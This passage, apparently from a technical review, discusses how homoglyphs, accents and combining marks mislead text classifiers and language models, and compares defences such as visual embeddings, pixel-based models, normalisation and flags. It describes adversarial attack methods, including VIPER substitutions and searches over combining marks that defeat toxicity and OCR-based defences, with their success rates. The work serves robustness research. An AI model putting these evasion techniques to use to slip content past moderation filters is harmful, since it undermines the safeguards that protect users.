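The effect also depended on which word was altered. In 55 per cent of the cases where the level fell, VIPER had altered a word from a list of twenty offensive words. Altering an offensive word in one comment lowered its level from 3.29 to 0.11, while adding an accent to *he* in another left the level about the same.

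### Four remedies for look-alike letters

The same study compared four remedies. The first replaces the learned character embeddings with the fixed 576-number pictures. The second trains the model on text in which VIPER has altered a fifth of the characters, and the third combines the first two. The fourth, rule-based recovery, replaces each unusual character with the plain letter or punctuation mark whose picture is closest.

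Visual embeddings alone helped a lot with pronunciation but slightly lowered the scores for labelling words and finding phrases. The pronunciation model takes the character vectors directly as input. In the other tasks, the vectors first pass through ELMo, which combines them into word vectors and then adds information from the rest of the sentence. Eger and colleagues suspect that this processing reduces the benefit.

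ELMo did preserve some of the visual similarity. The researchers compared each sentence with its altered version and with an unrelated sentence. When VIPER replaced 40 per cent of the characters with others chosen by name, the altered version was closer to the original than the unrelated sentence was in 81 per cent of cases with visual embeddings, and in 38 per cent with learned ones. But the word labeller had been trained only on clean text, so it had never learned to treat slightly shifted vectors like the originals.

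Combining visual embeddings with training on altered text worked better than using either alone. With half the characters altered, training on altered text raised the score for labelling words by about 12 points, measured as a percentage of the clean score. Visual embeddings alone lowered the score, but the combination raised it by about 20 points. This is probably because altered training text can teach the model to use the visual embeddings. If altered letters already lie near the originals, one altered example can help the model with many similar ones.

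Rule-based recovery almost completely undid the easy accents. On name-based replacements, the combination did better in every task except toxic comments. The results for a single toxic comment, whose correct level is 4, show how the remedies can differ:

| Text of the comment | No remedy | Altered training text | Visual embeddings | Both | Rule-based recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.29 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
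| Easy accents | 0.11 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 2.05 | 3.57 |
| Name-based replacements | 0.82 | 1.18 | 3.36 | 3.16 | 1.69 |

Recovery replaces each altered character with one plain letter, and a wrong choice gives the classifier a misspelling. A visual embedding keeps the character's resemblance to several letters, so later layers can use the context to resolve the ambiguity. But with 90 per cent of the characters altered, even the combined remedies left phrase-finding below 60 per cent of its score on unaltered text.

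Comparing pictures square by square also misses some obvious similarities. If the e in the example above moves slightly to one side, perhaps only 15 of its 40 filled squares still overlap the original, and the similarity drops to 0.38 although the letter has the same shape.

Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020), in *Visual Attack and Defense on Text*, therefore trained an image recogniser on 4,378 characters, each drawn 320 ways, varying the font, size and tilt. They used its internal vectors to find look-alikes for the 52 upper- and lower-case Latin letters. Volunteers accepted 697 of these look-alikes as similar, compared with 572 from the square-by-square method.

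The researchers also built a small image reader into a classifier and trained the two together to sort news, encyclopedia entries and customer reviews. The combined classifier was as accurate as an ordinary character-based one on clean text and more accurate on altered text, and training on altered text helped further. But classifiers that used raw pixel vectors did about as well, so the image reader's better representation of shape, which helped the researchers find look-alikes, did not clearly improve classification.

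### Reading a whole text as an image

Pixel-based models apply the same idea to whole texts. They work in four steps:

1. **Render.** A program draws the text in a chosen font, usually as a long strip.
2. **Cut.** It divides the strip into patches of equal size, without regard to where letters or words end.
3. **Encode.** The model multiplies the pixel values $p_i$ of each patch by a learned matrix $W$ and adds a learned vector $c$, so the patch's embedding is $x_i = W p_i + c$.
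4. **Predict.** A transformer processes these embeddings. In its first training it predicts hidden or upcoming patches, and a classifier built from it predicts a label.

*MIXAR* (Hu, Tai and colleagues, 2026) uses patches of 32 × 32 black or white pixels. The same matrix $W$ embeds any of the $2^{1024}$ possible patches. Every patch in the training data helps train $W$, so no patch has a separate embedding that could be left untrained, as a rare token does. If two patches $p$ and $p'$ differ in a few pixels, their embeddings differ by only $W(p - p')$.

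If the font draws Latin o and Cyrillic о identically, *doctor* and *dоctor* produce the same pixels, so the model must give both the same label, even if the altered word never appeared in its training data. Invisible characters leave no mark in the image. Control characters that reorder the display take effect during rendering, so the model receives the letters in the order a person sees them.

*Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021) describes an early translation system of this kind. The system drew each sentence as an image, moved a window along it, and passed the resulting vectors to a translation model that wrote ordinary text. On seven language pairs, the visual models matched or came close to ordinary translation models, and they handled look-alike characters and reordered letters better.

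PIXEL, published by Rust and colleagues in 2023, is a general language model trained to reconstruct hidden patches in images of English text. Developers can train it further as a classifier. MIXAR is one of several later models that generate text by drawing the next patch. These models need additional training to produce readable letters. For example, if the next letter is equally likely to be l or o, the best guess for each pixel separately is an average of the two, which produces a blur.

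### How well pixel models handle altered text

The clearest evidence for classification comes from *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which compared PIXEL with BERT, a model that uses ordinary tokens and had trained on similar English text. Both models learned two tasks, judging film reviews and deciding how two sentences relate, from 24,000 correctly spelt examples. A program then added realistic typing errors at rates up to 40 per cent.

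At the highest error rate, BERT lost 20.4 per cent of its clean accuracy on film reviews and PIXEL lost 3.5 per cent. On sentence pairs, the losses were 23.7 and 7.2 per cent. The errors lengthened BERT's token sequences by almost 30 per cent but reduced the number of PIXEL's patches by about 1 per cent, probably because some errors deleted letters.

PIXEL scores lower than BERT on clean text, though. In another experiment in the same paper, BERT reached 92.3 per cent on clean film reviews and PIXEL reached 85.9. If those scores apply here, heavy errors would reduce BERT to about 73 per cent and PIXEL to about 83. On clean sentence pairs, PIXEL is more than ten points behind, so even the heaviest errors would only bring the two roughly level. BERT is probably the better choice for text with few errors.

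A design that draws each token separately has produced more dramatic figures. In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a picture of 50 × 20 pixels for each token and predicts the next token as text. The researchers compared it with a model of similar size that had ordinary embeddings and the same training data. They measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow:

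$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i\right)$$

When the program altered half the characters, perplexity rose from 139 to 485 for the pixel model and from 269 to 79,457 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model was then worse than guessing evenly among all 32,001 tokens, which would give a perplexity of 32,001. On film reviews, the pixel model lost about half as much accuracy as the ordinary model.

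These figures probably overstate the benefit, because Yang and colleagues assumed that altered text keeps the token boundaries of the clean text. Under that assumption, the model could receive *dоctor* as one picture that looks just like *doctor*. In practice, the tokenizer would split the altered word, and the model would receive a separate picture of each fragment. They leave this problem unsolved.

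MIXAR avoids it by cutting the image instead of the text. Hu and colleagues trained versions with 116 million and 477 million parameters on eight languages. They compared them with GPT-2 and with MGPT-2, which trained on the same multilingual text as MIXAR. Both comparison models have 124 million parameters. One test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage, while bAbI asks simple questions about short stories, such as where a character is. A program replaced letters with entries from Unicode's confusables table. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on LAMBADA and then on bAbI:

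| Letters altered | GPT-2 | MGPT-2 | MIXAR, 116 million | MIXAR, 477 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 32.6 / 41.4 | 26.2 / 38.0 | 9.2 / 16.6 | 13.4 / 34.6 |
| 10% | 8.4 / 23.0 | 7.2 / 14.0 | 7.6 / 13.2 | 9.6 / 18.6 |
| 20% | 1.6 / 8.0 | 2.2 / 4.2 | 4.8 / 11.2 | 7.4 / 11.4 |
| 40% | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 6.4 | 2.6 / 3.6 |

With a tenth of the letters altered, the MIXAR models kept 54 to 83 per cent of their scores on unaltered text, and the other two models kept 26 to 56 per cent. The ranges overlap because GPT-2 kept 56 per cent on bAbI, while the larger MIXAR kept 54. GPT-2 also still gave more correct answers on that test. MIXAR moves ahead when more letters are altered, but all the scores are low at that point.

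The smaller MIXAR scored so low on bAbI in unaltered English that alterations could not lower its score much. Its score was below the 18.8 per cent that always naming the most common place would achieve in translated versions of the test.

Hu and colleagues used only look-alike characters that are convincing in MIXAR's own fonts, which should have made the test easier for the model. Even so, the larger model's bAbI score fell from 34.6 to 2.2 per cent when they replaced half the letters. They also show that the image of a passage looks almost the same after every replaceable letter has changed. Small differences in shape and spacing that a person would ignore evidently affect the model.

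Reading text as images helps speech systems more when the substituted characters closely resemble the originals. *Pixel-TTS* (2026) tested a system on sentences in which a program had replaced every letter that had a substitute. With homoglyphs, the word error rate was 35 per cent for image input and 120 per cent for character input. (The rate can exceed 100 per cent because extra words count as errors.) When digits replaced letters, as in *cl0sed*, the rates were 77 and 101 per cent respectively.

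*Pixel-KWS* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a program that listens for a typed keyword. On the easier of its two test sets, replacing letters with homoglyphs raised the error rate by 2.2 points with image input and 25.2 points with character input. Digits replaced fewer characters but raised it by 8.9 points with image input and 12.7 points with character input. A digit usually looks less like the letter it replaces than a homoglyph does, so image input helps less.

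### The costs of working with images

The main objection to pixel models is that they are less accurate on ordinary text. Hu and colleagues report average scores on a standard set of English language tests, most of them classification. BERT scored 80.0, PIXEL 74.1, and the finished versions of MIXAR 72.1 and 73.8. MGPT-2, which scored 74.0, is a fairer comparison for MIXAR because it used the same training text. By that comparison, pixel input lowered the score by about two points at a similar model size, and making the model four times larger recovered nearly all of the loss.

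Pixel models are also harder to turn into classifiers. Tang and colleagues trained BERT and PIXEL ten times at each of six learning rates. BERT succeeded every time, while PIXEL succeeded in eight or nine of the ten runs at the four middle rates and in none at the lowest and highest. Its successful runs fell from nine at a rate of 0.00004 to none at 0.00005, the highest rate.

Part of the cause seems to be what PIXEL learns first. Tang and colleagues left each language model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its vectors. The classifier labelled 86.1 per cent of film reviews correctly with BERT's vectors and 66.7 per cent with PIXEL's. Reconstructing images teaches a model about shapes, but leaves less information about meaning that a classifier can easily use. Training PIXEL on another language task beforehand made later training much more reliable.

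A model can also recognise a shape without knowing its meaning. On a test with seven topics, the larger MIXAR labelled 78.5 per cent of sentences correctly in its eight training languages but only 28.7 per cent in fourteen others. MGPT-2 scored 77.8 and 26.2 per cent. By the same reasoning, an image of the new dirham sign would give a model something to read but would not show that the sign stands for a currency.

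Performance can also depend on the font. MIXAR trained almost entirely on one font, and its performance dropped sharply when Hu and colleagues drew the text in another. Operators can avoid this drop by drawing all incoming text in the training font. This does not help if two characters look alike on the sender's screen but different in the operator's font. Hu and colleagues bundle a fixed set of fonts with their software, because programs that use the computer's installed fonts may draw the same text differently on different machines.

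The extra computation need not be a serious obstacle. Yang and colleagues draw every token on the list in advance, so the model only has to look up the pictures. In MIXAR's training data, a patch held on average 0.81 GPT-2 tokens of English, so the sequence of patches is about a quarter longer than the sequence of tokens. In Korean, a patch held almost five tokens because GPT-2's tokenizer splits Korean into very small pieces, so the sequence of patches is much shorter.

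It is uncertain how pixel models would perform at the size of current language models. Hu and colleagues stopped at 477 million parameters because their hardware could not train a much larger model. In the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, larger token-based models were better than smaller ones at reading typing errors but not styled letters. If this pattern holds at greater sizes, pixel input may be most useful for styled letters and homoglyphs. Developers might also add pixel input to an existing large model, as Lotz and colleagues did for translation in 2025.

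### Accents that mislead image readers

A sender can also search for alterations that mislead a model through the image of the text. To defend existing classifiers, *Bad Characters* proposed drawing the text as an image, converting the image back into text with *optical character recognition* (OCR) software, and classifying the result. Two years later, *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) showed how to defeat both this defence and models that take images as input.

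They used combining marks, the Unicode characters that add an accent to the letter before them. A program tried up to five marks in different places and kept those that harmed the system's output most. It needed access only to that output. The table shows performance before and after adding five marks. Translation scores measure overlap with a human translation.

| System | Measure | Before | After |
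|---|---|---|---|
| IBM toxicity classifier behind OCR | accuracy (%) | 87.6 | 31.8 |
| English–French translation behind OCR | translation score | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| German–English translation directly from images | translation score | 57.9 | 24.5 |

Two marks were enough to bring the toxicity classifier below 50 per cent. The German–English system uses the design by Salesky and colleagues, which had withstood many kinds of random noise. As with misspellings, withstanding random alterations did not mean that the system could withstand deliberately chosen ones.

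Boucher and colleagues then asked 194 people to judge twelve altered comments. On the six that the protected classifier got wrong, between 93.8 and 99.0 per cent of people answered correctly. The marks clearly did not prevent people from reading these comments, but the researchers had picked short sentences by hand, so the test is weaker evidence about long or ambiguous texts.

As a defence, they recommend deleting combining marks before drawing the text. This stops the attack they tested, but a sender could switch to accented letters that have their own code points, such as é and ą. Deleting those accents too would make some different words identical in languages such as Polish.

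Where accents matter, Boucher and colleagues suggest adversarial training instead. They warn that a model trained this way may learn to ignore changes that matter to a reader, and may assign a letter to a character that people can no longer recognise.

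## When inputs that look alike should share a representation

Replacing look-alike characters using a table, giving several words the same code, and drawing text as an image all make a classifier's inputs for different strings more similar. At the extreme, the inputs become identical and must get the same label. Whether that is desirable depends on what the label describes. An insult filter should treat *stupid* the same way whichever alphabet its letters come from. A fraud filter may work better if it can distinguish the spellings, because a company has little reason to put a Cyrillic letter in its own name.

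### What merging costs

Let $X$ be the exact string, $Y$ the correct label, and $C$ the merged class, meaning the group of strings that the program turns into one form. Merging two strings $x_1$ and $x_2$ costs nothing if every label is equally likely given either of them:

$$P(Y = y \mid X = x_1) = P(Y = y \mid X = x_2) \quad \text{for every } y$$

If the probabilities differ, the loss is the information that the exact string still carries about the label once the class is known:

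$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a label with two values, it is 0 when the label is certain and 1 when both values are equally likely.

In an invented example, a filter is trained on 1,000 messages that spell a brand in Latin letters, of which 50 (5 per cent) are fraudulent, and 20 that mix alphabets within the name, of which 18 (90 per cent) are fraudulent. If the two spellings are merged, 68 of the 1,020 messages are fraudulent, so the filter gives every message a 6.7 per cent probability of fraud. The average uncertainty about whether a message is fraudulent rises from 0.290 to 0.353 bits, so merging loses 0.063 bits of information per message.

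Merging the spellings removes the best warning sign of fraud, though the loss looks small because few messages mix alphabets. A filter that flags any message with a fraud probability above 50 per cent catches 18 frauds with 2 false alarms when the spellings are kept apart, but flags nothing when they are merged.

If the classifier sorted messages by the company they mention, merging the two spellings would lose no information it needs, because both refer to the same company.

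### The case for sharing

Strings that look identical should share a label when the label describes a message's effect on its reader, because readers act on what they see. *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (Deng, Linsky and Wright, 2020) shows a web address in Cyrillic letters that someone set up to demonstrate how well it could pass for Apple's. Similarly, a threat is just as threatening when an identical-looking Cyrillic letter replaces a Latin one. The argument is weaker for labels that describe the sender, such as honest or fraudulent, because the choice of letters may be evidence of the sender's intent.

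Rare variants also gain from the evidence about common ones. Suppose a variant occurs in $n$ training messages, and a share $p$ of all messages containing it are harmful. An estimate of $p$ from those messages alone has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the common spelling is frequent enough for its rate to be known accurately, borrowing that rate for a variant gives an error equal to the true difference between the two rates. With $p = 0.8$ and four examples of the variant, the standard error is 20 percentage points, so borrowing is better unless the true rates differ by more than that. With 400 examples, the threshold is 2 points. In the fraud example, the 20 mixed messages give a standard error of about 7 points, far below the 85-point difference, so the filter should keep the two spellings separate. Most variants have no training examples at all, so some form of borrowing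 is the only option for them.

Merging also leaves an attacker with fewer distinct inputs to try. For example, an eight-letter word with 65,536 homoglyph spellings becomes a single input. RobEn uses scores for stability and fidelity to balance this benefit against the harm of confusing different words.

### Characters with the same shape and different uses

Some typewriters had no keys for 0 and 1, because typists could use capital O and small l instead. Readers could tell from context, such as a date or a price, which character was meant. They can't do that with a booking code, which is why slashed zeros became common on computers.

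A program that looks up bookings must distinguish the letter O from the digit 0 in a booking code, or it may open the wrong customer's record. A program that only decides whether a message is a complaint can usually merge them, because the exact code has little to do with the answer. A filter that checks web addresses needs to keep similar characters separate. Fraudsters once imitated PayPal's address with *PayPaI.com*, which has a capital I in place of the final l, and a filter that merged those two letters could not tell the addresses apart.

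Merging lookalike letters from different alphabets can also make unrelated words identical. Latin p and Cyrillic р have the same shape, but the Cyrillic letter stands for the sound r. The Russian word *сор* (litter) looks exactly like the English word *cop*. In a long message, the surrounding words usually show which one is meant, just as they do for *bank*, so merging may do little harm. A one-word search query has no such context. Sharing evidence between the two words also does harm here, because the merged form would get most of its learned meaning from whichever word was more common in the training data.

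Turkish treats dotted and dotless i as separate letters. The first keeps its dot as a capital (i, İ), and the second has no dot in either form (ı, I). *Sık* means "frequent" and *sik* is an obscenity, so an abuse filter that merges the letters will either flag an everyday word or miss a vulgar one. Keeping them apart doesn't fully solve this, since people without a Turkish keyboard often type i for both. Many programs also merge the two by accident when they convert text to lowercase by English rules, which turn *SIK*, the everyday word in capitals, into the obscenity.

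### Chains of near matches

Merging similar characters into groups is consistent only if similarity is *transitive*, meaning that if $a$ resembles $b$ and $b$ resembles $c$, then $a$ resembles $c$. This holds for identical shapes but often fails for near matches. In many fonts 1 resembles l, l resembles i, and i resembles j, yet few people would mistake 1 for j. A program that merges along this chain represents *let* and *jet* identically. If it merges any two characters whose shapes differ by at most a distance $t$, a chain of $k$ steps can join characters up to $kt$ apart.

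Deng and colleagues treat visual similarity as transitive. They found 4,666 confusable characters in the Unicode Consortium's list that their fonts could display, and these fall into 1,313 groups. Most groups have ten or fewer members, but the largest has 71.

They also trained an image recogniser to find such groups automatically. Their program first adds a character to a group only if it resembles every member. This rule limits chains but makes the groups depend on the order in which characters arrive. For example, if l comes first, i joins it and j is left out, but if j comes first, i joins j. A later step merges whole groups whose members are similar enough on average.

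The recogniser was 91 per cent accurate at classifying whether two characters look alike, but the predicted groups matched the Consortium's much less well. For each known group, Deng and colleagues took the best-matching predicted group and divided the number of characters in both by the number in either. If a known group has four characters and the predicted group contains three of them plus one other character, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The average was 0.592, compared with 0.430 for a simple baseline. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a group of ten characters contains 45 pairs, so even a low rate of wrong pairs can introduce errors into many groups. Groups that are too broad cause practical problems, such as the false accusations that Shill and Nandi found with the full confusables list.

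### Spelling as evidence about the writer

People also choose spellings to convey more than the literal meaning of the words. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, compare *c u tonite* with *see you tonight*, which mean the same thing but may give different impressions of the writer. They showed people and language models pairs of tweets that differed in a single word, such as *nvr* and *never*. For each tweet, the raters scored its formality and the writer's carefulness from 0 to 100, and guessed the writer's age. The models' ratings generally correlated strongly with people's, but the spread of the ratings differed.

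Merging *nvr* with *never* should therefore do little harm when the label is a topic, but when the label is something like formality, merging them removes the only difference between the two tweets. Sperduti and Moreo warn that normalisation can also erase traces of dialect that a translator may need in order to preserve a character's role in a novel.

The rater instructions for *NoisyHate* (2023), a collection of altered spellings written by people, list three reasons for such spellings: getting past a filter (*Russ!an*), attracting attention (*brooooooo*) and wordplay (*democRAT*). Each reason affects the label differently. Evading a filter is weak evidence of harmful content, and a lengthened word may strengthen the sentiment. The wordplay in *democRAT* is itself an insult, which is lost when the text is converted to lower case.

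Data from Twitter suggest that tweets with altered spellings of a word can be much more negative than tweets with the standard spelling. In *CRYPTEXT*, Le, Ye and colleagues (2023) searched for tweets from November 2021 containing *democrats*, and 67 per cent of them were negative. When they added altered spellings of the word to the search, the share rose to 87 per cent. For *vaccine*, it rose from 46 to 61 per cent.

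If the results for the plain spelling stayed the same, more than 87 per cent of the added *democrats* tweets must have been negative. These tweets must also have made up at least 60 per cent of the combined results, far more than such spellings could plausibly account for on Twitter. The combined figures therefore depend on how the search mixed its results. But whether to merge the spellings depends on the gap between the plain and altered forms, and a sentiment classifier that merged them would lose information.

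Learned vectors can preserve spelling patterns without any special design. *A Subword Embedding Approach for Variation Detection in Luxembourgish User Comments* (2026) reports that words in which people write *èi* for the standard *éi*, such as *dèi*, *wèi* and *mèi*, cluster together. The paper interprets this as a sign that the vectors capture social meaning. The shared *èi* could also explain the clustering, because subword embeddings build a word's vector partly from its letter sequences. This would bring the words closer even if the spelling had no social meaning.

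The merging criterion measures only how well a string predicts the label, and some predictive information is better left unused. Nguyen and Rosseel cite studies in which readers associated unconventional spellings with lower intelligence. If past hiring decisions reflected that prejudice, dialect spellings would help a classifier trained on those decisions predict them. Merging those spellings with the standard ones would then be a loss by the criterion, although a fair employer would want it. Calculating $I(Y; X \mid C)$ makes sense only if the operator wants to reproduce the labels.

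### When a classifier ignores too much

A classifier is too *sensitive* if it changes its label when the correct label stays the same, as when replacing a letter in an insult with a homoglyph keeps the classifier from detecting it. It is too *invariant* if it keeps its label when the correct one changes. Making a classifier less sensitive can make it too invariant.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that an image classifier can give the same scores to images that look different. They built a classifier that can also run in reverse, from its final vector back to an image. Only part of that vector determines the scores for the 1,000 labels. They combined that part from one image with the rest of the vector from another and ran the classifier in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second one but had exactly the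 same scores as the first. An ordinary image classifier had the same weakness.

Their explanation uses the same quantity as the merging criterion. In the notation used here, the information in an input about its label splits into a part that the representation keeps and a part that it discards:

$$I(Y; X) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X \mid C)$$

Ordinary training rewards a network for increasing the first term. It doesn't reward the network for using every clue, so a network that gets most training examples right from a few clues can leave the others unused.

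Training for robustness can make this worse, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported for image classifiers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes an example, a classifier of handwritten digits that was mathematically guaranteed, on 87 per cent of test images, to give the same answer after any change of up to 0.4 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

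Changes within that limit can turn one digit into another. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand to do this, and for 88 per cent of them, at least 70 per cent of the people asked agreed on a new digit. The classifier with the guarantee matched people's labels on only 12 per cent of the edited images. Its proof was correct, but it guaranteed the old label even when the image now showed a different digit. Less robust models did better. On altered digits that people had relabelled, an undefended model matched the new labels 51 per cent of the time, while five robust models matched them between 8 and 27 per cent of the time.

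A simple distance between inputs does not measure how similar their meanings are. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with a task if inputs with the same label are always closer together than inputs with different labels. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the task, because anyone who had it could label an input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Edit distance is not aligned with sentiment, since one edit turns "not good" into "now good", while *𝕕𝕠𝕔𝕥𝕠𝕣* is six edits from *doctor* and means the same.

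Pixel brightness is a much cruder guide to which inputs should share a representation than a table of letters with identical shapes. Latin a and Cyrillic а look the same to readers, so merging them causes no error when labels depend on what readers see. The risk of error grows when a program also merges characters or words that only look similar.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same trade-off in text, although they swapped whole words instead of changing spelling. Their classifiers predicted how two sentences relate or whether two questions mean the same thing. In one pair of questions, replacing *difference* with *sameness* left a classifier 97.6 per cent confident that the questions were duplicates.

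Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, on sentences with random synonyms. They then searched for synonyms that would change its label and antonyms that would not. They also tried a balanced method that adds a term to the loss:

$$\alpha\, d(x, x_s) + \beta \max\left(0,\; m - d(x, x_a)\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two internal vectors, $x_s$ is the text with synonyms and $x_a$ the text with an antonym. The first part pulls synonyms towards the original, and the second pushes antonyms away until they are at least a distance $m$ from it. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each. The results for sentence pairs, in per cent, were:

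| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| With random synonyms | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| Balanced | 87.2 | 27.3 | 38.7 |

Training on synonyms made the model miss more real changes of meaning. The balanced method greatly reduced those misses but lost most of the protection against synonym swaps. The antonym figures may be somewhat too high, because swapping in an antonym does not always change the correct label. For spelling, developers could use a readable variant such as *bаd* as $x_s$ and a different word such as *bag* as $x_a$.

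### Similar in shape, sound or typing

A representation based on appearance places homoglyphs close together, but it may place other misspellings far from the intended word. *Fone* sounds like *phone* but starts with a different shape and is one letter shorter. A typist who hits a neighboring key may produce a letter that neither looks nor sounds like the intended one.

Grouping words by sound also causes errors. Soundex, an old method for matching names, keeps a word's first letter and replaces later consonants with digits, using the same digit for b, f, p and v. The classic version gives *Robert* and *Rupert* the same code, R163, but gives *night* and *nite* different codes, N230 and N300, because it counts the silent g.

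Merging strings that are similar in any one of these ways would also lengthen the chains. K can sound like c, c looks a little like e, and e is next to r on an English keyboard, so k would be connected with r. Le and colleagues instead require two kinds of similarity. Their version of Soundex treats look-alikes such as l and 1 as the same character, and a variant must also be within a set edit distance of the original. With a limit of one edit, a search for *republicans* finds *repubLIEcans* but not *republic@@ns*, which is two edits away. When several words match a variant, a language model ranks them by how well they fit the sentence.

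Correcting a typing slip usually discards less information about the sender than replacing a homoglyph with the letter it resembles. People often hit a neighbouring key by accident, but they rarely type a single Cyrillic letter inside an English word without meaning to.

### Three designs compared

A classifier can merge variants fully, give them nearby but distinct vectors, or receive the merged form with a *flag*, an extra input recording that the original differed. The table shows how each design handles the fraud example and the eight-letter word with 65,536 spellings. In the table, the flag records only whether the program replaced any look-alikes.

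| Design | Fraud probability for Latin and mixed spellings | Information lost per message | Distinct inputs from 65,536 spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full merging | 6.7% and 6.7% | 0.063 bits | 1 |
| Nearby vectors | 5% and 90%, if training separates them | none in principle | up to 65,536 |
| Merged form plus flag | 5% and 90% | none | 2 |

Full merging is the best choice when the difference between inputs carries no information about the label, as with the two ways of storing é. It guarantees the same output for every variant, but no later layer can recover the distinctions it discards.

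**Nearby vectors** usually require special training. Sperduti and Moreo describe a test of two French versions of BERT on misspelt words from legal, medical and email texts. The average similarity between the vectors of a misspelling and its correct form was only 19 to 39 per cent. In *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*, Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019) trained word vectors with an added task that places misspellings near the correct word, and report better results on several language tasks. Nearby vectors avoid the problem of chains, since the vector for i can lie between those for l and j without making l and j identical.

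If two inputs that look alike have nearby vectors, they are harder to separate when the difference matters. To give them probabilities of 5 and 90 per cent, a classifier with two labels needs scores (log-odds) of −2.94 and 2.20, a gap of 5.14. If its last step is a weighted sum and the vectors are 0.1 apart, the weight vector must have a length of at least 51. Earlier layers can learn to enlarge the difference, but only if doing so lowers the training loss. Nearby vectors also do not guarantee the same label, because an attacker can search the small remaining differences for one that changes it.

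**A merged form plus a flag** lets the classifier learn about the word and the alteration separately. In the fraud example, it can give the brand name a score of −2.94 and the flag a weight of 5.14. Because brands share the flag, examples of mixed alphabets in one brand's name also help the classifier judge them in another's. Le and colleagues propose both correcting altered spellings and using their presence as an extra signal, but they do not test the two together.

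A few separate flags, such as one for mixed alphabets, one for invisible characters and one for lengthened words, would keep much of the useful information while adding few inputs. A single flag for all alterations would not distinguish a typing slip from a Cyrillic letter. A flag that recorded the whole original string would lose no information, but it would give an attacker all 65,536 inputs again.

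Developers can also prevent the mixed-alphabet flag from ever lowering a message's fraud score, so that a sender gains nothing by adding look-alikes that the program can merge. But the flag also raises the scores of harmless messages. Di Cristofaro notes that the design of letters helps people and brands build an identity online, so unusual characters can become fashionable. If 180 harmless messages with a decorated brand name joined the 20 in the example, the share of fraud among mixed spellings would fall from 90 to 9 per cent. A filter that kept the old weight would mark all 180 as fraud, so its operator must keep re-estimating the flag's weight from recent messages.
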